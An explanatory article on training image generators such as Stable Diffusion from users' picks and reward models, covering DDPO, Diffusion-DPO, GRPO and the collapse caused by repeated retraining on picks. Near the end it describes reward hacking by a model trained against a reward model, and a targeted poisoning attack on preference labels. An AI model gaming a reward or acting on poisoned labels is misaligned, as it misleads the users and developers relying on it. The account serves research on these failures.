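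At Midjourney's 2023 price for processor time, generating a hundred images would have cost about $1.70, compared with seven cents for a grid of four. Training the generator costs more upfront, but the first four images it produces after training should be better.

### Fine-tuning on preferred images

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. The developer trains the generator on images that people or a reward model preferred, using the same method as in its original training. Holz may have been describing this method in his 2022 remark about what users liked making.

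Wu and colleagues used it to adapt version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. They scored images from DiffusionDB with HPS and grouped them by prompt. The top image for a prompt entered the training set only if

exp(r(x)) / [ sum of exp(r) over all n images for the prompt ] > 2 / n

where r is the HPS score. The left side is the image's chance of being picked under the Luce rule, so the winner had to be at least twice as likely a pick as it would be by chance. The garden grid would have failed this test, because its best image has a share of 0.46 and needs more than 0.5. Wu and colleagues applied the same test with the scores reversed to find clear losers. They ended up with 37,572 preferred and 21,108 rejected images, and added about 200,000 real ones so that the model would not forget what ordinary pictures look like.

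The researchers also trained the model on the rejected images, putting "Weird image." in front of each prompt so that the model learned to associate the phrase with the images' flaws. To generate pictures, they used classifier-free guidance, but with the model's estimate for "Weird image." in place of its estimate without a prompt, so that each denoising step moved away from those flaws.

For each of 100 prompts, five people then chose between an image from the adapted model and one that the original made from the same seed. The adapted model won on 72 prompts and the original on 28. According to the paper, a win required more than three of the five votes, but a simple majority seems more likely because every prompt had a winner. The gain was largest where the original picture had an obvious flaw, and pictures that were already good hardly changed. Some of the improvement may come from the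 200,000 real images, which had been filtered for beauty. Wu and colleagues trained a model on the real images alone to check this, but they compared it with the others only through selected examples and did not include it in the vote.

A service could apply the same method directly to its users' picks, without a reward model. It would have to be careful about labeling unchosen images as losers, because the three images a user passes over are often good too. Wu and colleagues' threshold excluded such images, but a pick alone provides no way to do so.

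### Following the reward's gradient

Fine-tuning trains the generator to imitate the pictures it is given, but doesn't identify what made them better. A reward model provides more information. Because it is a neural network, a program can calculate how a small change to each of an image's pixels would raise or lower the score. The result is called the gradient. The program can then continue the calculation back through the generator to find how to change the generator's weights so that the next image scores higher.

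Xu and colleagues do this in a method they call Reward Feedback Learning, or ReFL. For each prompt, the program

1. starts from random noise and runs the denoising rounds as usual, up to a randomly chosen point in the last ten of 40;
2. performs one more round, this time recording what it needs for the gradient;
3. jumps from there straight to a prediction of the finished image;
4. scores the prediction and adjusts the generator to make the score higher.

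The loss in the last step is λ · φ(r(x)), where x is the predicted image, φ converts the reward r(x) into a loss, and λ is a small weight, 0.001 in the experiments. The program alternates training on this loss with ordinary training on captioned images, which keeps the generator from optimizing for the score too quickly.

Xu and colleagues chose the last ten rounds after scoring predictions of the finished image made at different points in denoising. ImageReward gave every prediction from the first 15 rounds a low score. Good images began to stand out between rounds 15 and 30, and after round 30 the scores mostly separated good from bad. Using only the very last round made training unstable and gave poor results, so they vary the stopping point. ReFL therefore works mainly on the stage of denoising that fills in details. Much earlier rounds determine whether the tool shed ends up behind the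 trellis, and the gradient affects those rounds only indirectly, through the network that all rounds share.

Xu and colleagues compared ReFL with other methods by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each one, using ImageReward to score images in every case. People then ranked the results for 466 prompts from real users.

| Method | What it does with low-scoring images | Wins against the original model (%) |
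|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Changes the generator to raise their scores | 58.8 |
| Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning | Trains on them under the label "Weird image." | 55.2 |
| RAFT, one round | Discards them and trains on the best | 49.9 |
| RAFT, three rounds | The same, on each new model's images | 21.0 |
| Reward weighting | Trains on them with a smaller weight | 39.5 |

Two of the methods failed to improve the model. Xu and colleagues attribute the reward weighting result to the use of weights between 0 and 1. A bad image with a weight of 0.2 still trains the generator to produce similar images, only more weakly. The model got worse with each round of RAFT, which they attribute to overfitting. But they ran the competing methods themselves, and they note that both had succeeded in their inventors' own tests on other prompts, so the ranking may partly reflect how well each method suits this set-up.

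ReFL needs the labels only to train a good reward model, but it depends on that model more than reranking does. It uses the model's gradient to find changes that raise the score, whether or not a person would like them.

### Treating each denoising step as an action

Some useful rewards, such as a user's pick or the size of an image file after compression, have no gradient. For these, researchers used policy gradients, the family of methods that AI laboratories used to train language models with RLHF. These methods need only the reward and the probability of the model's actions that led to it.

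That probability was the obstacle, since nobody can compute it for a finished image. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by looking at one denoising round at a time. In the most common way of running a diffusion model, each round adds a little fresh noise to the network's result. The next, slightly cleaner image is therefore a draw from a bell curve, or Gaussian, whose centre the network chose and whose width is fixed, and the probability density of such a draw has a simple formula. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats each round as an action, like a move in a game. The reward is zero until the last round, when the program scores the finished picture. The update then follows

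average of [ r(x) · sum over all rounds of ∇ log p(next image, given the current image and the prompt) ]

where ∇ stands for the direction in which a change to the network's weights raises the quantity after it most quickly. If the picture scored well, training makes every step on the way to it more probable. Developers usually subtract the average reward first, so that the steps leading to a below-average picture become less probable. A losing image thus teaches the model something too.

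Black and colleagues tried rewards of several kinds:

- the size of the compressed file, which no caption in the training data mentions and no prompt can control;
- the score from a predictor of beauty trained on 176,000 human ratings;
- the similarity between the prompt and a description of the picture written by LLaVA, a vision-language model.

"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning", the 2023 paper that introduced the policy-gradient method DDPO, reports training on as many as 398 prompts at once. DPOK, another policy-gradient method from 2023, added a KL penalty and took its rewards from ImageReward. According to the DDPO paper, DPOK mostly trained a separate model for each prompt.

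#### A person as the reward

Policy-gradient training can also use people's judgments directly. In *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a person marked the images in each batch from the current model as good or bad and chose the best of the good ones. A small network then learned to map images to points so that the good ones lay closer to the best one than the bad ones did. Each image's reward was its similarity to the best one in this mapping, and DDPO trained the generator on these rewards. The next batch was generated from noise close to the noise that had produced the good images.

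The procedure resembles a Midjourney session in which a user picks a favourite from the grid, gets variations on it and picks again. It needed about 500 judgements to teach a model tasks such as drawing exactly one blue rose in a vase. D3PO, an earlier method for learning from people during training, needed 5,000 to 10,000 judgements per task. Both methods were tried on correcting badly drawn body parts, and Hiranaka and colleagues report that theirs was four times as efficient. So few judgements are enough because the evaluator has one narrow goal and judges every batch. The picks in a service's records come from thousands of people who want different things, so 500 of them would teach a model very little.

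#### Groups of images

The policy-gradient methods of 2025 compare images with one another. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed for language models, has the model produce several outputs for one prompt and scores them all. Each output's advantage is then

A(xi) = [ r(xi) − average reward of the group ] / spread of the rewards in the group

where the spread is the standard deviation. With the garden rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the steps towards the first two images more probable and the steps towards the other two less so. Dividing by the spread has a side effect. If the four images were nearly equal, with rewards of 0.10, 0.05, 0 and −0.05, their advantages would be exactly the same, and the model would learn as firmly from a negligible difference as from a large one.

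Many recent image generators use flow matching, a method related to diffusion that adds no randomness after the starting noise. Each step then has only one possible outcome, so a policy gradient has no probability to raise. Flow-GRPO solves this by adding randomness to the steps during training. DanceGRPO, from the same year, applies the group comparison to both diffusion and flow models, for images and video.

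A Midjourney grid is a group of four outputs for one prompt, so a service could in principle use a user's pick directly in this formula. If the picked image gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the advantages are 1.73 for the picked image and −0.58 for each of the others. But the update also requires every intermediate image produced while generating each picture. A service would have to store these images, or keep the seed and exact model version so that it could regenerate them.

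### Training on pairs without a reward model

Every method so far except HERO and plain fine-tuning on picks needs a reward model. Diffusion-DPO dispenses with it and trains the generator on the preference labels themselves. It adapts a method for language models from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually called DPO, which begins from the objective with the KL penalty described earlier. The model that maximizes that objective for a given prompt is

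π(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β · log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) + β · log Z

Any trained model therefore has a built-in reward. It behaves as if an image had a higher reward when it makes that image more probable than the frozen original does. The term with Z cancels in a comparison of two images for the same prompt, so a developer can put the built-in reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the generator until the formula predicts people's choices. This replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

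#### Denoising error in place of probability

The formula needs π(x), the probability of a finished output. This is easy to compute for a language model, because it is the product of the probabilities the model gave each word in turn. A diffusion model could reach the same picture of a garden from many different fields of noise, through many intermediate images. The picture's probability is the total over all these routes, and there are too many to add up. DDPO avoids the problem because it trains on images the model has just generated, so the route to each one is recorded. That doesn't work with a preference dataset, which contains only the finished pictures.

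Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, explain how Diffusion-DPO gets by without the exact figure. It measures how well a model can restore the picture. The program adds noise to a finished image and asks both the model in training and its frozen copy to estimate that noise. A diffusion model is better at removing noise from the kind of picture it tends to produce, and the theory behind its original training shows that a weighted sum of these errors bounds the image's log-probability. The stand-in for the log of π(x) / π₀(x) is thus

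s(x) = error of the frozen copy on x − error of the model in training on x

averaged over amounts of noise, with a weight that most developers keep constant. The loss for a picked image xw and a rejected image xl is

−log σ( β · [ s(xw) − s(xl) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). In practice, each update uses one random amount of noise per pair, not the full average.

Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 0.1000 on each of two garden images. After some training, the model's error is 0.0998 on the image the user picked and 0.1001 on the other. The values of s are 0.0002 and −0.0001, a difference of 0.0003. With β at 2,000, a typical value for this method, the model's implied probability that users would pick the winner is now 65 per cent, up from 50 per cent at the start.

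Training rewards the model for becoming worse at restoring the losing image, so the loss can stay the same even when the model becomes worse at restoring both images. If the error rose to 0.1001 on the winner and 0.1004 on the loser, the difference would still be 0.0003 and the loss would not change. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that models trained with Diffusion-DPO drifted towards oversaturated or distorted pictures while their error on the winners kept rising. It proposes weakening the push away from the loser whenever that push would increase the error on the winner.

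#### Results on Pick-a-Pic

Researchers usually train Diffusion-DPO models on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts after ties are removed. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, tested released Diffusion-DPO models on 500 prompts not used in training. Training raised the average PickScore from 21.87 to 22.26 for SDXL, a larger successor to the early versions of Stable Diffusion, and from 20.54 to 20.95 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a PickScore gap of 0.4 predicts that users will prefer the trained model's image about 60 per cent of the time. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports a gap of 0.53 for the same SDXL comparison, or about 63 per cent.

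The gains are modest for more than half a million labels, and the measure is biased towards this method because PickScore was also trained on choices by Pick-a-Pic users. A model that had learned only those users' peculiarities would also score well. But other scores rose too, including ImageReward, which was trained on annotators' judgements. SDXL's average on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, rose from 57.8 to 59.2 per cent. Its score for putting objects in the right place fell from 12.8 to 10.8, a change small enough to be chance. If the drop is real, it fits the earlier evidence that people's picks depend more on beauty than on layout.

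### One winner and three losers

A pick from a grid has three losers, and the pairwise loss can only handle them one at a time. The Luce rule gives the obvious replacement:

−log { exp( β · s(xw) ) / [ exp( β · s(x1) ) + … + exp( β · s(x4) ) ] }

The built-in rewards replace r in this formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* already contains it for language models, as the first factor in its formula for full rankings. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training language models to follow complex instructions, gives the version for one winner and several unranked losers.

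At the start of training, all four values of s are zero, and the loss pushes the winner up with a force of 0.75 and each loser down with a force of 0.25. If β · s later falls to −2 for the image with the three-armed gardener and is still zero for the other three images, the force on that image drops to 0.04, while the force on each of the other two losers rises to 0.32. Training thus concentrates on the losers whose s is still as high as the winner's. The full loss also takes slightly less computing than three separate pairs, because each update needs noise estimates for four images instead of six.

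Researchers have published closely related losses for images. *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025), on generated product images for online shopping, divides the images for a prompt into a positive and a negative set and trains the model to rank every positive above every negative. A grid with one pick is the case where the positive set has one image. Diffusion-LPO, which Wang and colleagues discuss, uses Plackett's model to train on ranked lists of images.

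Wang and colleagues' own method, LAIR, uses the size of the differences as well as the order. They score all the images for a prompt with a reward model and convert the scores into Luce probabilities. Then they subtract 1/N, where N is the number of images, to get a weight w for each. For the garden grid the weights are about 0.21, 0.03, −0.08 and −0.15. The loss is

− sum of [ w(xi) · s(xi) ] + (λ / N) · sum of s(xi)²

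and it is smallest when s(xi) = N · w(xi) / (2λ). Each image therefore has a definite target, and training stops pushing once the model reaches it. Diffusion-DPO's loss has no such stopping point, because a wider gap between winner and loser always lowers it further. LAIR as published takes its weights from a reward model. A service could instead use the picks themselves, with weights of 0.75 for the picked image and −0.25 for each of the others, although it would then lose the information about how close the contest was.

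### One label for the whole picture

When a user picks an image of a garden because the gardener has two arms, her label applies to the whole image, including the sky and the shed. It also applies to every denoising step, even the early ones, when the gardener was still a vague dark patch. Working out which parts of the image and which steps led to the user's choice is called credit assignment.

Language models also have this credit assignment problem, since a worker may reject a long answer for one false sentence. But a language model writes each word once and doesn't revise it, so the fault can be traced to particular words. An image model changes the whole image in every round, and a flaw such as a third arm may emerge gradually over ten rounds. DDPO gives the final reward to all rounds equally, and Diffusion-DPO applies each label evenly to all parts of the image and all noise levels.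 With enough labels, irrelevant differences should average out, since the winner's sky is better in some pairs and worse in others. The main effect of the problem is therefore to increase the number of labels a developer needs.

One remedy is a preference model that can assess unfinished images. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) trains one on Pick-a-Pic that takes the denoising step into account, and uses it to compare images partway through generation, so that each step gets its own winner and loser. This brings back the separate preference model that Diffusion-DPO was meant to remove. The model also has to extrapolate to half-denoised images, because people have labelled only finished ones.

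Xu, Li and colleagues try to recover the missing information from the pair itself. Their example is a prompt for a robot with the number 42 on its chest, where one image may win only because its digits are legible. Their method, ToPO, adds the same noise to both images and finds where the frozen model's errors on the two differ most, at four levels of noise. It then uses the network's links between words and regions of the picture to favour areas that match something in the prompt, such as "42", over background texture. The resulting map determines where and at which rounds the update is strongest, while the label still determines which image wins.

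With only 500 updates, ToPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore to 21.54, compared with 21.24 for the same training with uniform weights. In a blind study with 16 participants, people preferred its SDXL images to those of Diffusion-DPO in 63 per cent of comparisons. When the researchers randomly shuffled the weights, PickScore still reached 21.38, about halfway between the two earlier scores. Much of the PickScore gain therefore seems to come from using uneven weights, wherever they fall. However, the researchers ran each version only once, and shuffled weights showed no such benefit on ImageReward.

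### Old picks and new images

Diffusion-DPO normally works offline, meaning the developer collects all the comparisons before training begins. The images therefore come from whatever models were available when the comparisons were collected. Pick-a-Pic's images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, and early variants of SDXL.

The age of the images matters most for methods that imitate the winners. In Xu, Li and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic's winners raised its PickScore from 20.54 to 21.18, more than Diffusion-DPO did. The same fine-tuning lowered SDXL's score from 21.87 to 21.48. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) found a similar contrast and suggests it arises because Pick-a-Pic's images are much better than what version 1.5 produces but worse than what the finished SDXL produces. However, *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization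 for Diffusion Model Alignment* reports that such fine-tuning slightly raised SDXL's PickScore, from 22.03 to 22.24. In both comparisons, Diffusion-DPO did better on SDXL than imitation did, probably because it learns from the difference between two images and doesn't need either to be good.

A developer can also be more selective about which old images the model imitates. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) scores the dataset's roughly one million images with a preference metric and keeps the top 500 as demonstrations. This discards nearly all of the users' choices, except for whatever the metric learned from them.

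Online methods generate new images from the current model during training. DDPO and GRPO usually score these images with a reward model trained on earlier choices, so PickScore can end up scoring images unlike any that people saw when they made those choices in 2023. People have to judge the new images to keep the preference data current, as they do in HERO and at Midjourney's rating parties.

A live service collects such judgements continuously. In the Discord data that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, users of a single newcomers' channel upscaled images for about 42,000 usable prompts in 38 days, or about 1,100 a day. At that rate, the channel would have matched the number of picks in the HPS dataset in just over three weeks, with every pick made on images from the model Midjourney was then offering. A company with many such channels could train on the picks, release an improved model,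 and collect picks on the new model's images the following week.

Those picks would still reflect a slightly older version of the model, because the model changes as soon as training begins. Black and colleagues correct for this by weighting each step by how much more or less probable it has become since the model took it. The correction becomes inaccurate once the model has changed a lot, so they limit the size of each update. A service would have to do the same, or retrain a little at a time and collect new picks between rounds.

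### What developers report

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 show that developers now combine offline and online methods. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, Qwen-Image from Alibaba and JoyAI-Image from the retailer JD both used Flow-GRPO. Wan-Image used a variant called Dense GRPO, which gives feedback throughout denoising instead of only at the end. The survey also finds that developers of models that both interpret and generate images increasingly use DPO to balance these abilities as well as to make pictures more attractive.

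*Z-Image* (2025), the report on another openly released model, describes training with offline DPO followed by further RLHF. For the DPO stage, the developers used only qualities that can be checked, rather than judgements of beauty or style, because finding enough informative pairs of that kind by hand would have been a serious bottleneck. If a prompt asked for certain words in the picture, an image that spelled them correctly was the winner and one that misspelled them was the loser. Vision-language models proposed many such pairs and human annotators worked alongside them, so this stage did not depend on the choices of a service's users.

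Z-Image's developers thus lacked the kind of label that a service like Midjourney has in abundance. But their automatic checks measure accuracy, which users' picks reflect unreliably. A company with both could use picks for taste and automatic checks for accuracy.

Picks would not be easy to use in this kind of training, however. Z-Image's developers found that DPO's progress depended heavily on how different the winner and loser were, and they arranged the pairs into a curriculum to make learning smoother. A developer can control that difference when constructing pairs. The four images in a grid are often nearly equal in quality, so a service would have to sort its picks, perhaps with a reward model, before arranging them this way.

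## What repeated training on users' picks does to the output

A company that trains each new model on users' picks from the previous model's images applies the same preferences repeatedly, so even a mild preference can come to decide almost the whole output. Ferbach and colleagues calculated this effect for a grid like Midjourney's. In the procedure they studied, curated retraining, the developer trains the next model only on the images that users picked and needs no reward model.

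The cycle can also happen outside Midjourney. Ferbach and colleagues point to JourneyDB, a public dataset of images that Midjourney users upscaled. Anyone who trains an image model on it is training on those users' picks, whether or not Midjourney does.

### One round of picks

The calculation treats each image in a grid as a separate draw from the current model. A user picks one by the Luce rule, and the next model learns to produce images exactly as often as users picked them. Write p(x) for the probability that the current model produces image x. The picked image can be in any of the K positions, so the chance that it is x is K times the chance that x comes up in the first position and wins. The next model therefore produces x with probability

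p(x) · H(x), where H(x) = average of K · exp(r(x)) / [ exp(r(x)) + S ]

and S is the sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 images in the grid. The average covers all the sets of images that x might have to compete with. An image with H above 1 becomes more common in the next model, and one with H below 1 becomes rarer.

The formula multiplies K by x's chance of winning a grid in which it appears. That chance is below 1, so H(x) never exceeds K. The limit exists because an image can't win a grid it isn't in. If one garden in a thousand has a greenhouse, about four grids in a thousand contain one, so even if users always pick it, at most four gardens in a thousand will have a greenhouse after one round. A kind of picture that starts at one in a million needs at least ten rounds to take over.

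### A preference of three to one

Suppose the model draws sunny gardens 20 per cent of the time and overcast ones 80 per cent. The value of exp(r) is 3 for a sunny garden and 1 for an overcast one, so a user who saw one of each would pick the sunny one three times out of four. In a grid of four, H is 1.72 for sunny gardens and 0.82 for overcast ones, so the sunny share rises to 34 per cent after one round of training. The table gives the percentage of sunny gardens for different grid sizes.

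| Images per grid | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 28 | 38 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 34 | 53 | 72 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 43 | 69 | 87 |

With four images per grid, the share of sunny gardens reaches 97 per cent in the sixth round and 99 per cent in the seventh. Users would still choose the overcast garden in a quarter of direct comparisons, but the model has almost stopped drawing it. With a weaker preference for sunny gardens, 55 to 45, the share would take about 30 rounds to rise from 20 to 95 per cent.

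Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K · (variance of exp(r)) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward among the images the first model can produce. In the example, the average starts at 1.4 and the variance at 0.64, so the theorem guarantees a rise of 0.16, and the actual rise is 0.29. The average can never exceed exp(r*), so it can't go on rising by a fixed amount. The variance must therefore shrink to zero, and in the end every image has the same, highest reward.

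The variance can rise before it falls. In the example, it climbs from 0.64 to almost 1 over the first two rounds, as sunny and overcast gardens become about equally common, and then declines. A company that measured variety after each release might conclude that training on picks was making the output more diverse, just before the output started to narrow.

Some variety survives even in the limit. If users like sunny gardens seen from above exactly as much as sunny gardens seen from the gate, both have the same H, and their ratio never changes. The theorem also doesn't include prompts. Since users compare only images made for the same prompt, it is best applied to one prompt at a time. Images made for a garden prompt would all become sunny, but they would still show gardens even if dragons were more popular.

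### RLHF with a shrinking penalty

In a very large grid, the sum in the denominator is close to K times the average of exp(r). Each round then multiplies an image's probability by exp(r(x)), apart from a constant, and after t rounds the probability is

p₀(x) · exp( t · r(x) ) / Z

where p₀ is the first model and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The output of RLHF with a KL penalty has the same form, with 1/β in place of t. Ten rounds of picks from very large grids thus lead to the same model as RLHF with β at 0.1. Small grids slow this down. Three rounds with four images per grid multiply the odds of a sunny garden by about 10.5, as RLHF with β at 0.47 would, while unlimited grids would multiply them by 27.

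In RLHF, the developer chooses β, which sets the balance between reward and closeness to the original model, and training settles at that balance. Curated retraining keeps moving toward higher reward because each new round has the same effect as lowering β, even though nobody decided to lower it.

### When users disagree

The theorem assumes that all users share one reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random differences in taste and shows that the output still converges. But when the model trains only on users' picks, a tiny change in reward can reverse the result. Sunny gardens eventually make up all of the output if their reward is ahead by 0.01 and disappear if it is behind by 0.01, though users would hardly notice the difference.

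But Zhao and colleagues draw the random part of the reward separately for each image in a grid, so it doesn't represent lasting tastes, such as a user's consistent liking for overcast gardens. Such tastes can change the outcome. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer sunny gardens three to one, 40 per cent prefer overcast ones three to one, and everyone makes the same number of picks. With two images per grid, the output still becomes entirely sunny gardens. With four, the sunny share settles at 90 per cent, and with no limit on grid size, at 70 per cent. Larger grids help preserve overcast gardens because they more often contain one for the minority to pick. When 90 per cent of gardens are sunny, nearly two-thirds of four-image grids have no overcast garden, so users who want one have to pick something else. The collapse in the theorem thus depends on agreement among users as well as on repetition.

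*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a conflict between a company, which selects images to train on, and the public, which decides which of the resulting images to share or upvote. If the two share any favourites, only those images survive. For example, if the company likes sunny gardens best and the public likes gardens with people best, the output narrows to sunny gardens with people. Empty sunny gardens and overcast gardens with people both disappear. If the two have no favourites in common, only the company's favourites survive, and the public only influences which of them remain.

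The company's advantage depends on the model training directly on the company's selection, while the public's choices only enter the growing dataset. If both selections had their full effect in every round and the grids were large, the output would move towards images with the highest sum of the two rewards, which could be compromises that are neither the company's favourites nor the public's.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that, when the two sides have different favourites, this kind of procedure can't simultaneously preserve images that only one side likes best, give both sides equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on the first model. The proof applies to two selections made one after the other, whereas users of an image service choose in parallel, each from their own grids. In the simple garden example, that difference is enough to avoid the conflict. If the sunny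 and overcast groups are equally large and each grid has four images, the output settles at half sunny and half overcast from any starting mixture.

### Experiments with small images

A real model never fits its training data perfectly, and the data are finite. In their main experiment, Ferbach and colleagues kept 2,500 of 50,000 generated images in each round. A kind of picture that makes up one image in 5,000 would be missing from a sample of that size about 60 per cent of the time, and a model that fitted the sample exactly would never produce it again. Training errors can also accumulate from round to round. Earlier researchers found that models retrained on their own unfiltered output got much worse.

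The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships, and an image classifier stood in for the users. When the reward was the classifier's estimate that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. This confirms the direction of change that the theory predicts but gives little evidence of how fast it would happen, because the simulated preference was extreme, with an obvious airplane given about 148 times the weight of an image that was obviously something else.

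Ferbach and colleagues also tested a reward more relevant to image services, which favored images the classifier was confident about, whatever they showed. Some classes still became more common than others, because the classifier was more confident about them. Individual images did not get worse, and precision, which measures how many generated images look like real ones, rose during training. But mainly because of this imbalance, the collection as a whole became less like the real photographs, a change that a company would have missed if it judged its model one picture at a time.

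Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, also let users' preferences change. In their theory, each round moves these preferences slightly towards the new model's average image. Almost any kind of picture can end up dominating if it starts far enough ahead in both the model's output and users' preferences. In their CIFAR-10 runs, a starting preference for airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10 to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds, while a starting preference for cats shifted the output towards cats.

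These runs do not isolate the effect of changing tastes. Preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way in each round, and a fixed preference for airplanes would also have led to airplanes. The evidence Wei and colleagues cite that AI changes people's tastes comes largely from writing, where biased assistants shifted users' opinions. If image models have a similar effect, ratings become less useful as a warning, because people who are used to a model's style will vote for it.

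### Mixing in fresh data

The usual remedy is to train each new model partly on data that users' picks have not shaped. If a is the share of such reference data, the next model produces x with probability

a · p_ref(x) + (1 − a) · p(x) · H(x)

where p_ref is the distribution of the reference data. In the example with one shared preference of three to one, grids of four, and reference data in which 20 per cent of gardens are sunny, the output settles at these levels:

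| Share of reference data (%) | Final share of sunny gardens (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 87 |
| 25 | 67 |
| 50 | 40 |
| 75 | 26 |

Even a small amount of reference data prevents the favoured images from making up all of the output, but it also limits changes that users want. With 75 per cent reference data, years of picks would raise the share of sunny gardens by only six percentage points. The increase would be just as small if users favoured images with correctly drawn hands.

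Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model can move only so far when reference data make up more than 1 − 1/K of the total, which is 75 per cent for a Midjourney grid, where K is 4. With the same K and 90 per cent reference data, no image ever becomes more than one and a half times as common as it was in that data. Zhao and colleagues found that above the same threshold the model approaches the same final distribution from any starting point, and that small changes in reward have only small effects on that distribution. The proofs require this threshold, but in the garden example much smaller shares of reference data are enough to keep both kinds.

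Trained models behaved much as the theory predicts. When Ferbach and colleagues made two-thirds of the training images real, the CIFAR-10 classes stayed about equally common while the average reward rose and then levelled off. When Wei and colleagues used 90 per cent real images, the classes stayed close to equal whether the simulated users had started out preferring airplanes or cats. At the strength of preference in the experiments, their proof of this stability applies only when fewer than about one image in ten billion comes from users' picks, so the runs are better evidence than the proof.

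Wei and colleagues also tested whether a developer can save on real data by choosing it carefully. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to remain at least 8 per cent of the output, and assumed that images of these classes were expensive to collect. When an even mixture of real images made up half the training data, the four classes missed the target, ending at 5.9 to 7.7 per cent. An algorithm that chose which real images to add kept them at 8.4 to 11.3 per cent, although real images made up only a third of the data. This cost 7 per cent more than the even mixture. Raising the even mixture to 80 per cent of the data also met the target, but cost about 50 per cent more than the algorithm's choice.

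Ferbach and colleagues' results also hold if the reference data are unfiltered images from the first model rather than photographs, and a company could store such images cheaply. Images from the web are less dependable, since many are products of other models and their users' choices. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) analyses several models that train on one another's output. In this setting, more selection by users sometimes moved the output further from their preferences in the long run, although with a single model it always moved the output closer.

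### Hostile picks

A competitor could try to steer this process by hiring people to pick the wrong images. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that the outcome depends on the covariance between real and hostile users' rewards. If hostile users tend to like what real users like, the average reward still rises. If they tend to like the opposite, the average reward is no longer guaranteed to rise, though real users' preferences may still win out. In the garden example, if a fifth of all users were hostile and chose overcast gardens three to one, sunny gardens would still come to dominate the output.

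An attacker who chooses which preference labels to falsify can do much more damage than the same number of random errors. Wei and Zhang simulated users who ranked the ten CIFAR-10 image classes from airplanes (10 points) down to trucks (1 point). A reward model learned from pairwise labels and then selected 25,000 of 50,000 generated images for each round of training. When the researchers reversed 20 per cent of the labels at random, the image generator still produced a fair number of images from the favourite classes, though results varied between runs. When an algorithm chose the 20 per cent that would do the most damage, the generator eventually produced mostly images from the three classes that users liked least. The attack also worked on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

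A single round had a large effect. Honest labels gave an average reward of 6.36, and targeted attacks reduced it to between 5.47 and 5.65. A model that drew all ten classes equally often would score 5.5, so the attacks removed nearly all of the gain from honest labels.

The reward model made this possible, because it applied what it had learned from the false labels to every image it selected. A company that trains directly on picked images would be harder to mislead in this way. Fresh data gave only partial protection, because it pulled the output back towards the mix of classes in the real photographs but not towards the classes users wanted. Wei and Zhang point out that screening out unusual picks could also exclude users with minority tastes, who can look like attackers.

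Such an attack would be difficult in practice. The attacker would have to know what the service's users like, collect images from its current model, and get the false picks into the training data. The simulations assumed that a known proportion of the false labels would get through. The number of false picks needed may not be the main obstacle, since about 275 extra picks a day would have made up a fifth of the total in the Discord channel that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied.

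### House style, reward hacking and bias

Midjourney's images have a recognisable style. The essayist gwern complained of a "Midjourney look" with many colours and single centred figures, often sexualized women. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from users' choices. Midjourney described the version 7 images in its first rating round as plain and "unopinionated", which suggests that much of the style comes from later training, including training on ratings. But a single round of training on beauty votes could be enough to produce a house style. Strong guidance and a collection of attractive training images could also contribute.

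Choosing from a grid may also favour pictures that stand out from the others. A strongly coloured picture catches the eye next to three muted ones, even if the user would tire of it on a wall. Users' picks record their first impressions, so repeated training would push the output towards such pictures.

David Holz has apparently written a post about this problem. The *‘Midjourney’ directory*, a page of links on gwern's website, lists it under the description "The perverse effect of optimizing for user ratings of images". The square brackets around the description suggest that it is the website's summary, not Holz's wording. It is not clear from the description which effect he meant or whether he had seen it in Midjourney's models.

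Reward hacking, a separate danger, occurs when training produces images that a reward model scores highly but people don't like. Curated retraining on real picks avoids this in the narrow sense, because a person has chosen every training image. A company loses that protection if it uses a reward model to choose the images. When the ImageReward researchers trained Stable Diffusion this way with RAFT, people liked the results much less after three rounds than after one. Under Ferbach and colleagues' theory, the reward should have risen each round. The ImageReward researchers blamed overfitting, but reward hacking could have contributed, and either would mean that a premise of the theory had failed.

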